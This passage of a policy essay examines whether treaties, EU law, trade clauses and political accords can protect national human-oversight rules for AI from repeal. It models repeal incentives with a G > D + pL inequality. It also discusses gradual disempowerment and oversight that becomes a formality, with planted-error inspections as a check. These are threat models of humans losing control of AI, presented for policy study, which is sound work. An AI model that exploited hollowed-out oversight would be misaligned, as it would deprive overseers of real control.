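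EU members have ended many investment treaties by mutual agreement. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled in Achmea that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two member states was incompatible with EU law. In May 2020, 23 members signed an agreement to end their investment treaties with one another. The agreement states that the treaties' survival clauses "shall not produce legal effects". These treaties, about 200 in all, make up roughly 35 per cent of the 585 investment treaties that had ended worldwide by the end of 2023.

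Investors had no say in this decision. A company that had built a factory in 2015, relying on a clause that guaranteed ten more years of protection, lost that protection because two governments no longer wanted it to be able to sue. An investment treaty therefore works as an external anchor only as long as the other government wants to keep it. In this case the other governments were also facing claims, so they had little reason to insist on keeping the treaties.

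The agreement did not reopen cases that had finished before the Achmea ruling, and it does not affect treaties with countries outside the EU, so American and Japanese investors keep any rights they had. It also left out the Energy Charter Treaty, the basis of the claims against Spain. In 2024 the EU and 26 of its members declared that this treaty had never allowed claims by EU investors against member states. That declaration does not bind courts outside the EU, and courts in Washington, Canberra and Singapore have continued to enforce awards against Spain. EU governments can still withdraw their consent to future claims.

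### Romania's two promises

Romania could not keep both its promise to the EU and its promise to investors. In the late 1990s it offered companies that invested in its poorer regions exemptions from customs duties and other incentives. Ioan and Viorel Micula, brothers with Swedish citizenship, built food and drink factories in one such region, where the incentives were due to last until April 2009. But the EU treated the incentives as unlawful state aid and wanted Romania to end them before it joined. Romania repealed most of them in early 2005 and became a member in 2007.

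The brothers claimed under an investment treaty between Romania and Sweden. In December 2013 a majority of the arbitrators awarded them and their companies about €178 million, including interest. The arbitrators accepted that Romania had a sensible reason for the repeal and had not acted in bad faith. But they found that Romania had led the investors to expect the incentives for the full period, and should have told them much sooner that the incentives would end.

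After Romania began to pay, the Commission decided in 2015 that the compensation was itself illegal state aid, because it gave the investors what the repealed incentives would have given them. It ordered Romania to recover the money. Romania would now breach EU law by paying and the ICSID Convention by not paying. The UK Supreme Court let the brothers enforce the award in Britain in 2020, while the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in 2024.

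In terms of the inequality, repealing the incentives cost Romania damages, while keeping them would have put EU membership at risk. Membership was worth far more than €178 million, so the repeal was an easy choice. Romania kept the stronger commitment, but breaking the weaker one still led to two decades of litigation. A government that makes several outside commitments should check whether one of them may later require it to break another.

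### Whether the fear of claims prevents new rules

Investment treaties can protect investors whether a government reverses a good policy or adopts a better one. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, solar investors won awards against Spain over its cuts, and an oil company won one against Italy over its drilling ban. Critics worry less about the awards than about governments not introducing rules for fear of a claim. Mehranvar and colleagues assert that the mere threat of liability has a "profound chilling effect", but they do not test this.

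It is hard to test whether the threat of treaty claims deters governments from changing policy, because an abandoned proposal often leaves no public trace. The best evidence comes from ministers' own explanations. In 2013 New Zealand's government said it would introduce plain cigarette packaging but wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's law, including a claim by Philip Morris under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed that claim in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law the following year. Denmark's climate minister said in 2022 that ending oil and gas production before 2050 could have exposed the state to very expensive claims. His government may also have worried about compensation under Danish law.

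For a study published in 2016, Van Harten and Scott interviewed officials in the Canadian province of Ontario and found that ministries had begun to check proposed environmental rules for the risk of trade disputes and investor claims. Such checks might stop a useful rule or only lead officials to draft it more carefully.

There is also evidence that governments often go ahead despite investors' claims. Australia kept its packaging law throughout the dispute. In 2012 the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim over Germany's 2011 decision to close its nuclear power stations. Germany kept to the decision, and in 2021 it settled with the plants' owners for about €2.4 billion. In a doctoral thesis, Côté found little sign that investment treaties had held back Canadian regulation of health, safety and the environment. And if Poulsen is right that few officials understood the treaties, the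 treaties cannot have deterred many of them before the first claims arrived.

These findings are fairly consistent if fear of claims depends on experience and money. A government that has never faced a claim may not think about the risk. A rich government that has faced claims can usually afford to defend its policy, and the clearest effect on such countries is delay. The danger is greater for a small state that has already lost once, since even a weak case can cost millions to defend and a single award could equal a year's health spending. Such a state might hesitate to set a new limit on mining, or on AI systems if a foreign company supplies them, without anyone outside the ministry learning why.

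## Which international commitments now cover human oversight of AI

Governments have made very few international commitments on human oversight of AI, and the most detailed ones have not taken effect. By late October 2026, a Council of Europe convention on AI had only one of the five ratifications it needs, and the EU has postponed its main rules on human oversight until at least December 2027. Some trade agreements instead limit what regulators can demand from software companies. In September 2026, President Trump obtained promises from six technology companies and agreed to hold talks with China, but no court can enforce either.

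A commitment works as an external anchor only if it requires something definite, an outsider can enforce it, breaching it has consequences for the government, and leaving it is hard. EU law comes closest to meeting all four conditions.

### What the Council of Europe convention asks for

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, which has 46 member countries and is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Article 8 obliges each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" (Council of Europe, 2024), but does not require a person to do the overseeing.

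An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) only encourages governments to provide for human oversight. It lists ethical guidelines, codes of practice, audits and education programmes among the possible forms of oversight. A government could therefore comply with Article 8 without giving any official the power to stop an AI system.

Article 15 is more promising. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, the people affected must have effective procedural safeguards. According to the explanatory report, these should include human review, either before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and the people overseeing it should have the competence, training and authority to do that job. These measures are close to human oversight in the practical sense. But by its own terms, the report is not an authoritative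 interpretation of the treaty, and it leaves each government to decide which systems significantly affect human rights.

The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. This exemption depends on how a system is used. The convention covers a face recognition system when police use it to find burglars, but a government can exempt the same system when an intelligence service uses it to find spies.

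Governments can either apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU said it would apply the principles through its AI Act. A government can change its choice at any time by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General. Norway could therefore replace binding rules for companies with voluntary guidance without breaching the convention.

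The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls this a "get-out clause" for the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private activities to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because every party has to address the risks from companies. But a party can do so through voluntary measures, so the practical difference may be small.

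### Who would enforce the convention

The parties would meet in a conference that can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes. Each government would have to report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two governments disagree, they must negotiate or find another peaceful solution. The conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out.

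The AI convention lacks both a court with compulsory jurisdiction and a right for individuals to bring cases, the two features that Moravcsik considered decisive for the human rights convention. Someone harmed by an automated decision could still go to the Strasbourg court, but would have to show that the decision violated a right in the human rights convention.

The new convention relies more on domestic supervision. Each party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Such a body could object if a government weakened human oversight. But the same government would fund the body, and if it left the body short of staff, the conference could only criticise it.

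A party can easily leave the convention. It can give notice at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. A government that gave notice on 10 January would no longer be bound from 1 May. Unlike most investment treaties, the convention has no survival clause to keep obligations in force after a party withdraws.

### Why the convention is not yet in force

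The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October, of which only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three member-state ratifications were still missing. Even if four more parties had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

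The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, reported that Britain, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force that November. But Britain and Norway had only signed it, and France had not signed separately.

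No other EU country had signed separately. If none does, the three ratifications will have to come from among 15 other members of the Council of Europe, seven of which are candidates for EU membership. Once the convention takes effect, it will bind EU countries through the EU, and none will be able to withdraw alone.

Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification requires parliamentary votes and legal checks that signing does not, and governments may be wary of a conference that would interpret the convention and monitor them. Portfolio also cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is formally a binding treaty but so far mainly sends a signal. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but that duty would hardly stop a government from repealing one approval requirement.

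### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives welfare benefits. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, spot malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system, for instance with a stop button. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

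Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. A parliament that had required an official to approve every decision to cut off welfare benefits could therefore repeal that rule without breaching Article 14, as long as officials could still intervene. The Act also sets no minimum time for an official to review each case. A regulator could argue that eight seconds is too short for effective oversight, but would have to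 prove this case by case.

Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. A company may make such decisions if it needs them for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. People can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. But a national law can authorise fully automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, so a welfare ministry could ask its parliament for permission.

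### Why no member state can repeal Article 14 alone

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member country without a national law to put it into effect. If the Hungarian parliament exempted Hungarian banks from Article 14 once that article applied, Hungarian judges would have to disregard the exemption, and the Commission could take Hungary to the Court of Justice. A government that wanted to escape the Act entirely would have to take its country out of the EU.

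Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, and a welfare office that ignored the rules might pay nothing. National authorities also do most of the supervision, so a government funds and staffs the offices that check its own ministries. Like the convention, the Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.

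According to the Act's first recital, EU countries may not add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. They may, for example, give workers stronger protection. EU law might prevent a parliament from setting a stricter limit on AI autonomy in some other field.

### The EU postponed its own rules

No member country can change the AI Act alone. The Commission has to propose a change, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments then have to agree to it.

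The EU used this power before most of the high-risk rules had applied. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 for systems built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would need to follow were not ready. The Brussels Times reports that the amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

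Article 14 is still in the Act, and unfinished standards are a reasonable ground for delay, but nobody has to comply with it in the meantime. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems for public authorities get a longer deadline instead of this exemption. Companies now have an extra 16 months to sell other stand-alone systems that may never have to meet Article 14.

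The same amendment that relaxed some of the EU's rules on AI also banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. Still, the amendment shows that EU membership protects Article 14 much better from one government than from a majority of governments that want to reduce the burden on companies.

The Commission can also remove a use from the list of high-risk AI uses if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the national governments can block the removal, but if neither does so in time, it takes effect without a vote.

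### What candidate countries must adopt

The AI Act is part of the acquis, so a country that joins the EU must accept it in full unless the accession treaty grants extra time. From the day the country joins, the Act's rules apply there to the same extent as in the rest of the EU. Before joining, the candidate has to repeal conflicting laws, name supervisory authorities and find people who can inspect AI systems. If it has not done enough, the Commission can hold up its progress towards membership, using the conditionality that worked before earlier enlargements.

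The convention lets countries choose how to deal with private companies, and Ukraine told the Council of Europe that it would use "other appropriate measures". Joining the EU would also remove that choice, because Ukrainian companies would have to follow the AI Act.

Candidate countries have to adopt whatever rules the EU has at the time, including any delays. Montenegro hopes to join in 2028, and Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to stand-alone systems by then on the present timetable. If the EU postpones the rules again, Montenegro could join before they apply. It could require human oversight earlier under its own law, but EU accession would not protect that law from repeal. Montenegro might also have to remove any provisions stricter than the Act once the Act applied there.

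### Source code clauses in trade agreements

A regulator may want to read an AI system's source code to check whether people can actually override the system. Under the AI Act, an authority can demand the source code of a high-risk system if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Some trade agreements restrict such demands because software companies fear that governments will pass their code to local competitors.

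Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA, no member government may demand access to the source code of a company from another member, or to any algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using the company's software. A regulator or court can still obtain the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure.

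Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, has a narrower ban. It covers only mass-market software, leaves out software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. Governments can require a company to change its code to comply with the law, but the article has no explicit exception for a regulator's investigation. A government that demanded the code of mass-market software might have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, for instance by proving the demand was necessary to protect health or to enforce another law.

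In both agreements, these rules do not apply to government purchases, so a welfare ministry that buys an AI system can make access to the code a term of the contract.

Critics say the clauses obstruct oversight. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in 2022 that restricting access to source code would make software companies less accountable. The USMCA exception names regulators and courts, but not independent researchers or people affected by automated decisions. It also refers to a "specific" investigation, which may not cover a routine check of every system before it goes on sale. A cautious ministry might drop a planned check if its lawyers could not guarantee that the agreement allowed it.

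Defenders reply that most oversight does not depend on reading code. A law can require a stop button, trained staff or a right to human review, and inspectors can test all of these by using the system. Inspectors can also learn less from the source code of modern AI than from that of older software, because much of what a modern system does depends on numbers, called weights, that it learned from data. A regulator that wants to know whether a hiring system treats women fairly would usually learn more by running thousands of test applications through it than by reading its code.

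The defenders have the better argument about human oversight. Canada could require employers to let a person reverse any automated rejection of a job applicant without making any American company reveal its code. The critics are more convincing about inspection before sale. If Canada required every seller of hiring software to deposit its source code with a regulator, the United States could argue that this was not a specific investigation. Panels have not yet settled how far the exceptions go, or whether model weights count as source code.

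The American position has changed more than once. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting a source code clause in WTO talks on digital trade because it wanted more freedom to regulate technology companies, and the text those talks produced in 2024 has no such clause. Under Trump, the United States has again asked for such promises. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to require American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The USMCA will expire in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it. Its first joint review, scheduled for July 2026, gave each of them a chance to ask for changes.

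Only governments can enforce these clauses, through panels and retaliatory tariffs much like those under WTO rules. A member can leave either agreement on six months' notice. Governments face penalties for demanding too much from software companies, but one could abolish all its human oversight requirements without breaching either clause. The clauses therefore cannot anchor human oversight, though they can limit one method of checking AI systems.

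A few newer agreements mention how governments should manage AI. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, members agree to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI. A government could therefore repeal an oversight law and still claim to comply.

### Political promises made in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reported. A few days later, he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super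 Intelligence Force".

The accord might improve human oversight in practice, because an outside auditor could check whether a company's staff can stop its systems. But it does not anchor a government's policy externally. The companies made the promises to their own president, and no foreign government could complain if he or his successor stopped asking for them.

The United States had announced an agreement with China four days earlier. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An agreement to talk does not require either country to keep people in control of AI, though it could help each learn what the other is doing.

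President Biden and Xi Jinping had made a more specific statement in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a real limit on AI autonomy, and both countries have an obvious interest in keeping to it. But it is only a political statement, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check that it is complying.

Some politicians want a binding agreement. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. In the same resolution, Parliament said that AI in EU institutions should remain under human oversight. The resolution does not bind governments, and no such agreement exists.

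The table compares the main commitments as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Commitment | What it requires | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Oversight suited to the risk, not necessarily by people | National bodies; the conference can only recommend | Criticism from other parties | Just over three months' notice |
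| AI Act, Article 14 (applies from December 2027) | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | National authorities, the Commission and courts | Fines for companies; court action and possible fines for governments | By leaving the EU, though a majority can amend the Act |
| EU data protection law (in force) | Limits on decisions a computer makes alone | Individuals, data protection authorities and courts | Fines and damages | By leaving the EU, though a majority can amend the law |
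| USMCA, Article 19.16 | No oversight; limits demands for source code | The other two governments | Higher tariffs | Six months' notice |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | No oversight; limits demands for mass-market source code | Other member governments | Higher tariffs | Six months' notice |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits at six companies | Nobody | Bad publicity | At will |
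| US-China dialogue | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | Nobody | Diplomatic friction | At will |

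## Whether outside commitments could protect national AI safeguards from repeal

Most international commitments on human oversight have not taken effect, so nobody has yet seen whether they would stop a government from repealing an AI safeguard. Experience with courts, tariffs and energy subsidies suggests that such commitments could help in a country that depends on others, as long as outsiders can check how the safeguard works in practice. They would probably fail once the governments enforcing them also wanted the safeguard gone.

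### How those who gain from AI could weaken its safeguards

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI make more decisions on its own. As AI replaced workers, more income would go to the owners of AI systems, who could spend it to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

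Governments would also have less reason to resist. States serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that funded itself by taxing AI profits and automated its police would need its citizens less, much as governments with large oil revenues already depend less on their citizens' taxes. Elections and oversight boards might survive but have little effect.

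This forecast is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. But even if the larger forecast is wrong, safeguards could be at risk when companies that profit from automation lobby more effectively than the people the safeguards protect. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, though he considers this influence reversible. He thinks society's dependence on AI would be harder to reverse, which is a reason to anchor safeguards early.

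Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI autonomy in some fields. But they expect such rules to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

The case for an external anchor is an inference from their account. In the inequality G > D + pL, lobbyists can lower the domestic loss D by persuading voters that an approval step wastes time and money. They have less influence over a foreign court or a committee of foreign ministers, who largely determine the probability p and the external loss L. In the invented example, repeal brings a gain of 10 and a domestic loss of 4, so a safeguard without an anchor is repealed. With an anchor of L = 12 and p = 0.8, the expected loss from repeal rises to 13.6. Even if lobbying cuts D to 1, the expected loss is 10.6, which still exceeds the gain,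 so the safeguard survives.

However, the largest AI companies also do business in the enforcers' countries and can lobby the enforcers there.

### When AI makes repeal more profitable

Suppose better AI systems let a ministry replace far more of its staff, so the gain from repeal rises from 10 to 15. The government would now repeal the safeguard, although outsiders are as determined as before. To prevent this, they would have to raise p to about 0.92 or L to 13.75. If the gain passed 16, even certain punishment would not be enough, because D and L add up to only 16.

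Outsiders may also become less willing to punish repeal, because AI gives them the same temptation. A government that wants to drop its own approval requirements has little reason to punish a neighbour for doing so. If p falls to 0.4, the expected loss from repeal is 8.8, which is less than even the original gain of 10, so the safeguard is repealed.

These two changes are likely to happen together. Suppose p drops by 0.05 for every point G rises. The safeguard would then survive only until G reached 12.25, instead of 13.6 if p stayed at 0.8.

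| Situation | Gain from repeal | Expected cost of repeal | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.6 | Holds |
| AI raises the gain | 15 | 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.6 | Falls |
| Enforcers share the temptation | 10 | 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.8 | Falls |
| The gain and the penalty both rise by half | 15 | 4 + 0.8 × 18 = 18.4 | Holds |
| The same, but enforcers share the temptation | 15 | 4 + 0.4 × 18 = 11.2 | Falls |

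*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a similar problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty makes such a promise credible only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise, and AI might bring so much growth that sums now considered large would seem trivial. The paper calls this the "power shift" problem. It also describes a "type shift" problem, the familiar worry that leaders may change their aims or leave office and be replaced by successors.

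A fixed fine therefore deters countries less as AI makes them richer. The threat of losing market access should weaken less, because the loss grows with the exports at stake. But the last row of the table shows that even a growing penalty fails if enforcers become reluctant to use it.

### States that lead in AI depend less on others

According to Patell and Guest, states keep promises to one another partly because they expect to deal with one another again, and a state with overwhelming AI capabilities might lose this incentive. They doubt that such dominance is technically possible. But a state can ignore its partners without it, as the American tariffs on Canada and Mexico showed in 2025.

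One reply is that even the leaders rely on foreign suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that "no actor is fully autonomous". American companies design the leading AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and Japanese companies are important suppliers of some of them. Losing a single input can stop production much further down the chain.

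This dependence gives the suppliers leverage only if they are willing to use it. The Netherlands would lose much export income by cutting off American customers, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. Neither would be likely to take that risk if Congress repealed an approval requirement for welfare decisions. The objection is therefore largely right about the United States, and probably about China too.

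It is much weaker for most other countries, which buy their chips and AI models abroad and need foreign markets. An anchor could still protect safeguards on how these countries use AI. If Montenegro requires that an official be able to stop an AI benefits system, the rule applies wherever the system comes from. But Montenegro's commitments can't limit which models American or Chinese companies build.

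### When every government wants the safeguard gone

Critics of international AI agreements often say they would be unstable because each party could gain an advantage by leaving first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines this with a model of two rivals. In the model, an agreement is more stable if leaving first only slightly improves a party's chance of winning the AI race and staying in greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides.

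By that reasoning, external anchors are probably weakest for the limits on AI autonomy that matter most to national security. A country that lets AI systems conduct AI research without human approval might gain a decisive military lead over its neighbours. A requirement that officials approve benefit cuts should be much easier to anchor, because dropping it saves on salaries but brings no military advantage.

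The model covers cases where one party leaves while the other still wants the agreement. An outside commitment cannot protect a safeguard that all the parties want to drop, because nobody would remain to punish the breach. No published work seems to address this case for AI, but it has happened with other commitments. In 2020, 23 EU governments agreed to cancel their investment treaties with one another, including the survival clauses, when those treaties no longer suited them. The EU also postponed its own rules on high-risk AI before most of them began to apply.

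Outside commitments still offer some protection, mainly because governments are rarely tempted to weaken safeguards at the same time. A country with large AI companies gains more from weak safeguards than one that mainly buys AI systems, so some governments will probably keep objecting to a joint repeal. A joint repeal is also public and slow, which gives opponents a chance to organise. This protection is modest, since the EU took less than nine months to agree on its postponement.

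Some would argue that a rule ought to go if every government wants to drop it and voters agree. Kulveit and colleagues caution that companies may have used their growing wealth to shape what governments and voters want. An outside commitment provides no way to tell whether all the members have genuinely changed their minds or have been successfully lobbied.

### Whether enforcement could be fast enough

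International enforcement is slow. The Hungarian station Klubrádió waited five years for a ruling, and Spain first paid an award over its energy subsidy cuts about twelve years after making them. In that time, a government could automate an entire welfare system, dismiss the officials who reviewed its decisions and lose the knowledge needed to restore human review. If it then lost in court, it might be unable to comply with the ruling.

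*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, tries to solve this problem. It would send in inspectors who understand the latest AI systems, and its deadlines for rulings are measured in "hours and days". An executive council could then order extra monitoring or make a state give up AI hardware. Much of the procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is meant to be fast enough that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but no government has tried it.

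Most national safeguards probably do not need anything so fast. A parliament repeals a law in public, usually with some notice, and a court can order the repeal suspended while it considers the case. Poland reinstated its Supreme Court judges within weeks of such an order in 2018. Interim orders would work less well against a government that was ready to defy the court, or one that kept the law but stopped applying it.

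Speed also has a drawback, because an enforcer that acts within hours has little time to hear the other side, whether or not its order is justified. In June 2026, for example, the United States restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern, and the company announced the same day that it was withdrawing both models. Anthropic believed the order rested on a misunderstanding.

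### Approval by people who cannot judge

Human oversight could become a formality even without bad faith. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI decisions may become too complex for people to review properly, and the reviewers may need other AI systems to help them. Oversight boards would still meet and politicians would still sign the laws, but they would have little control over what happened.

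In the invented example, hollowing out a reform brought a gain of 7, compared with 10 for open repeal, and an expected loss of only 2.2. If AI raises the gain from open repeal to 15 and hollowing out still brings 70% of it, the gain from hollowing out rises to 10.5, which makes it more tempting.

In Vietnam and Hungary, laws stayed in force while governments escaped their effects, so inspections should cover what officials do as well as what the law requires of them. Inspectors could measure how long officials spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI system. They could also plant errors, for example by putting 50 plainly wrong recommendations among the 5,000 cases an office handles in a month. If officials caught 45 of them, the approval step would be doing some good, but if they caught only three, it would be a formality.

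Regular inspections of this kind might raise the chance of punishment for hollow compliance from 0.1 to 0.8. With D still at 1, the expected loss would rise from 2.2 to 10.6, compared with a gain of 10.5, so inspections could make hollow compliance unattractive, but only barely.

Inspectors can use planted errors only if they know the right answer. They usually do when a system has confused two people with the same name, but they may not when it predicts who will commit fraud. If AI systems become better than officials at such predictions, an official who overrules them will often be wrong. It might then make more sense to replace approval of every case with a requirement that people be able to examine patterns of decisions, reverse decisions and shut the system down. A treaty that fixed today's approval procedures for decades could hinder that change.

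### Investment claims against later safeguards

Foreign AI companies might use investment treaties to challenge a safeguard. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, describes two possible claims. A company that invested before a country had any AI law could argue that costly new duties for high-risk systems defeated its legitimate expectations, and so broke the treaty's promise of fair treatment. Or, if the state made the company disclose how its algorithm works, the company could claim that the state had in effect expropriated its intellectual property, though it would have to show that the investment had lost a substantial part of its value.

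Data centres made up more than a fifth of the world's investment in new foreign projects in 2025, according to a United Nations report that Eftekhar cites. BIICL (2026), a London institute for international law, calls technology regulation one of the most significant emerging areas of dispute between investors and states. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* surveys cases in which investors have challenged national security measures on technology. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, advises investors in AI data centres on what to do before a dispute becomes foreseeable.

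Law firms have an interest in publicizing such claims, and Eftekhar, who considers AI disputes very likely, cites none over human oversight. The threat may also deter fewer governments than critics fear. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, observed that most of the evidence for such deterrence came from anecdotes and case studies. A state that loses can usually keep its law if it pays compensation. Requiring a company to build in a stop button should cost it far less than Spain's cuts cost solar investors, although banning a fully automated service might destroy the whole business.

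*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) finds the current rules unpredictable and proposes writing human-centric AI principles into investment treaties. This would help tribunals, but governments would have to renegotiate many treaties. An easier precaution is to adopt the safeguard before investors arrive, or at least to announce it early. Romania lost its case against the Micula brothers partly because it warned them too late that their incentives would end. A candidate for EU membership could tell AI companies now that it will have to apply the AI Act, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they hadn't expected the rules.

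### Which kinds of leverage could work

The outside loss L has to come from something the government wants and outsiders can withhold. The comparison below is mostly inferred from earlier cases, since nobody has yet used any of these commitments to defend a human oversight rule.

| Leverage | Where it is strongest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Countries that export AI products and services | Does not reach systems used only at home |
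| EU membership | Candidates that are close to joining | The EU has no reward left to withhold after accession |
| Public money | Governments that rely on foreign funds | A determined government can do without it |
| AI chips | Countries that cannot make advanced chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Frontier models | Countries that rely on foreign models | Users may switch, and the supplier may not want to defend the safeguard |

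An advantage of market access is that it can protect safeguards without anyone deciding to punish a repeal. If the EU allows only hiring systems that people can stop, a Canadian company that wants European customers has to build in that ability even if Canada repeals its own rule. The company would probably keep the stop button in the product it sells in Canada too, but Canadian employers would not have to let anyone use it.

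EU membership remains the strongest incentive for the few countries that can still earn it. For existing members, EU funding may be more effective. It probably sped up reform under Hungary's new government, though Orbán's government had chosen to lose some of it rather than meet the conditions. The EU will soon have a new opportunity to attach conditions to its funding. After EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November 2026, The Brussels Times reported that the EU was mobilising around €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres. The EU could require the recipients to let inspectors test human oversight. But it wants the centres to help it catch up with American and Chinese companies, which it estimates will take at least €500 billion of investment, and a government that fears falling behind will not welcome more conditions.

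Few places make AI chips, but control over their supply would probably do little to protect a national safeguard from repeal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 plants that matter for AI chip production, so outsiders can monitor new supplies fairly easily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the states controlling this supply could use it to pursue other objectives. Those could include human oversight abroad. However, Barnett notes that chips are much harder to track once sold, and a welfare office needs only a few to run an existing model. Cutting off a country's chips would also be far out of proportion to the repeal of one approval requirement, so few governments would believe the threat.

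### What happened to foreign access in June 2026

Some reports suggest that the United States has already used access to frontier models as leverage over other countries. Washington did cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June, but Hürriyet Daily News (2026) is misleading in describing this as a two-week cut-off of "all foreign nations".

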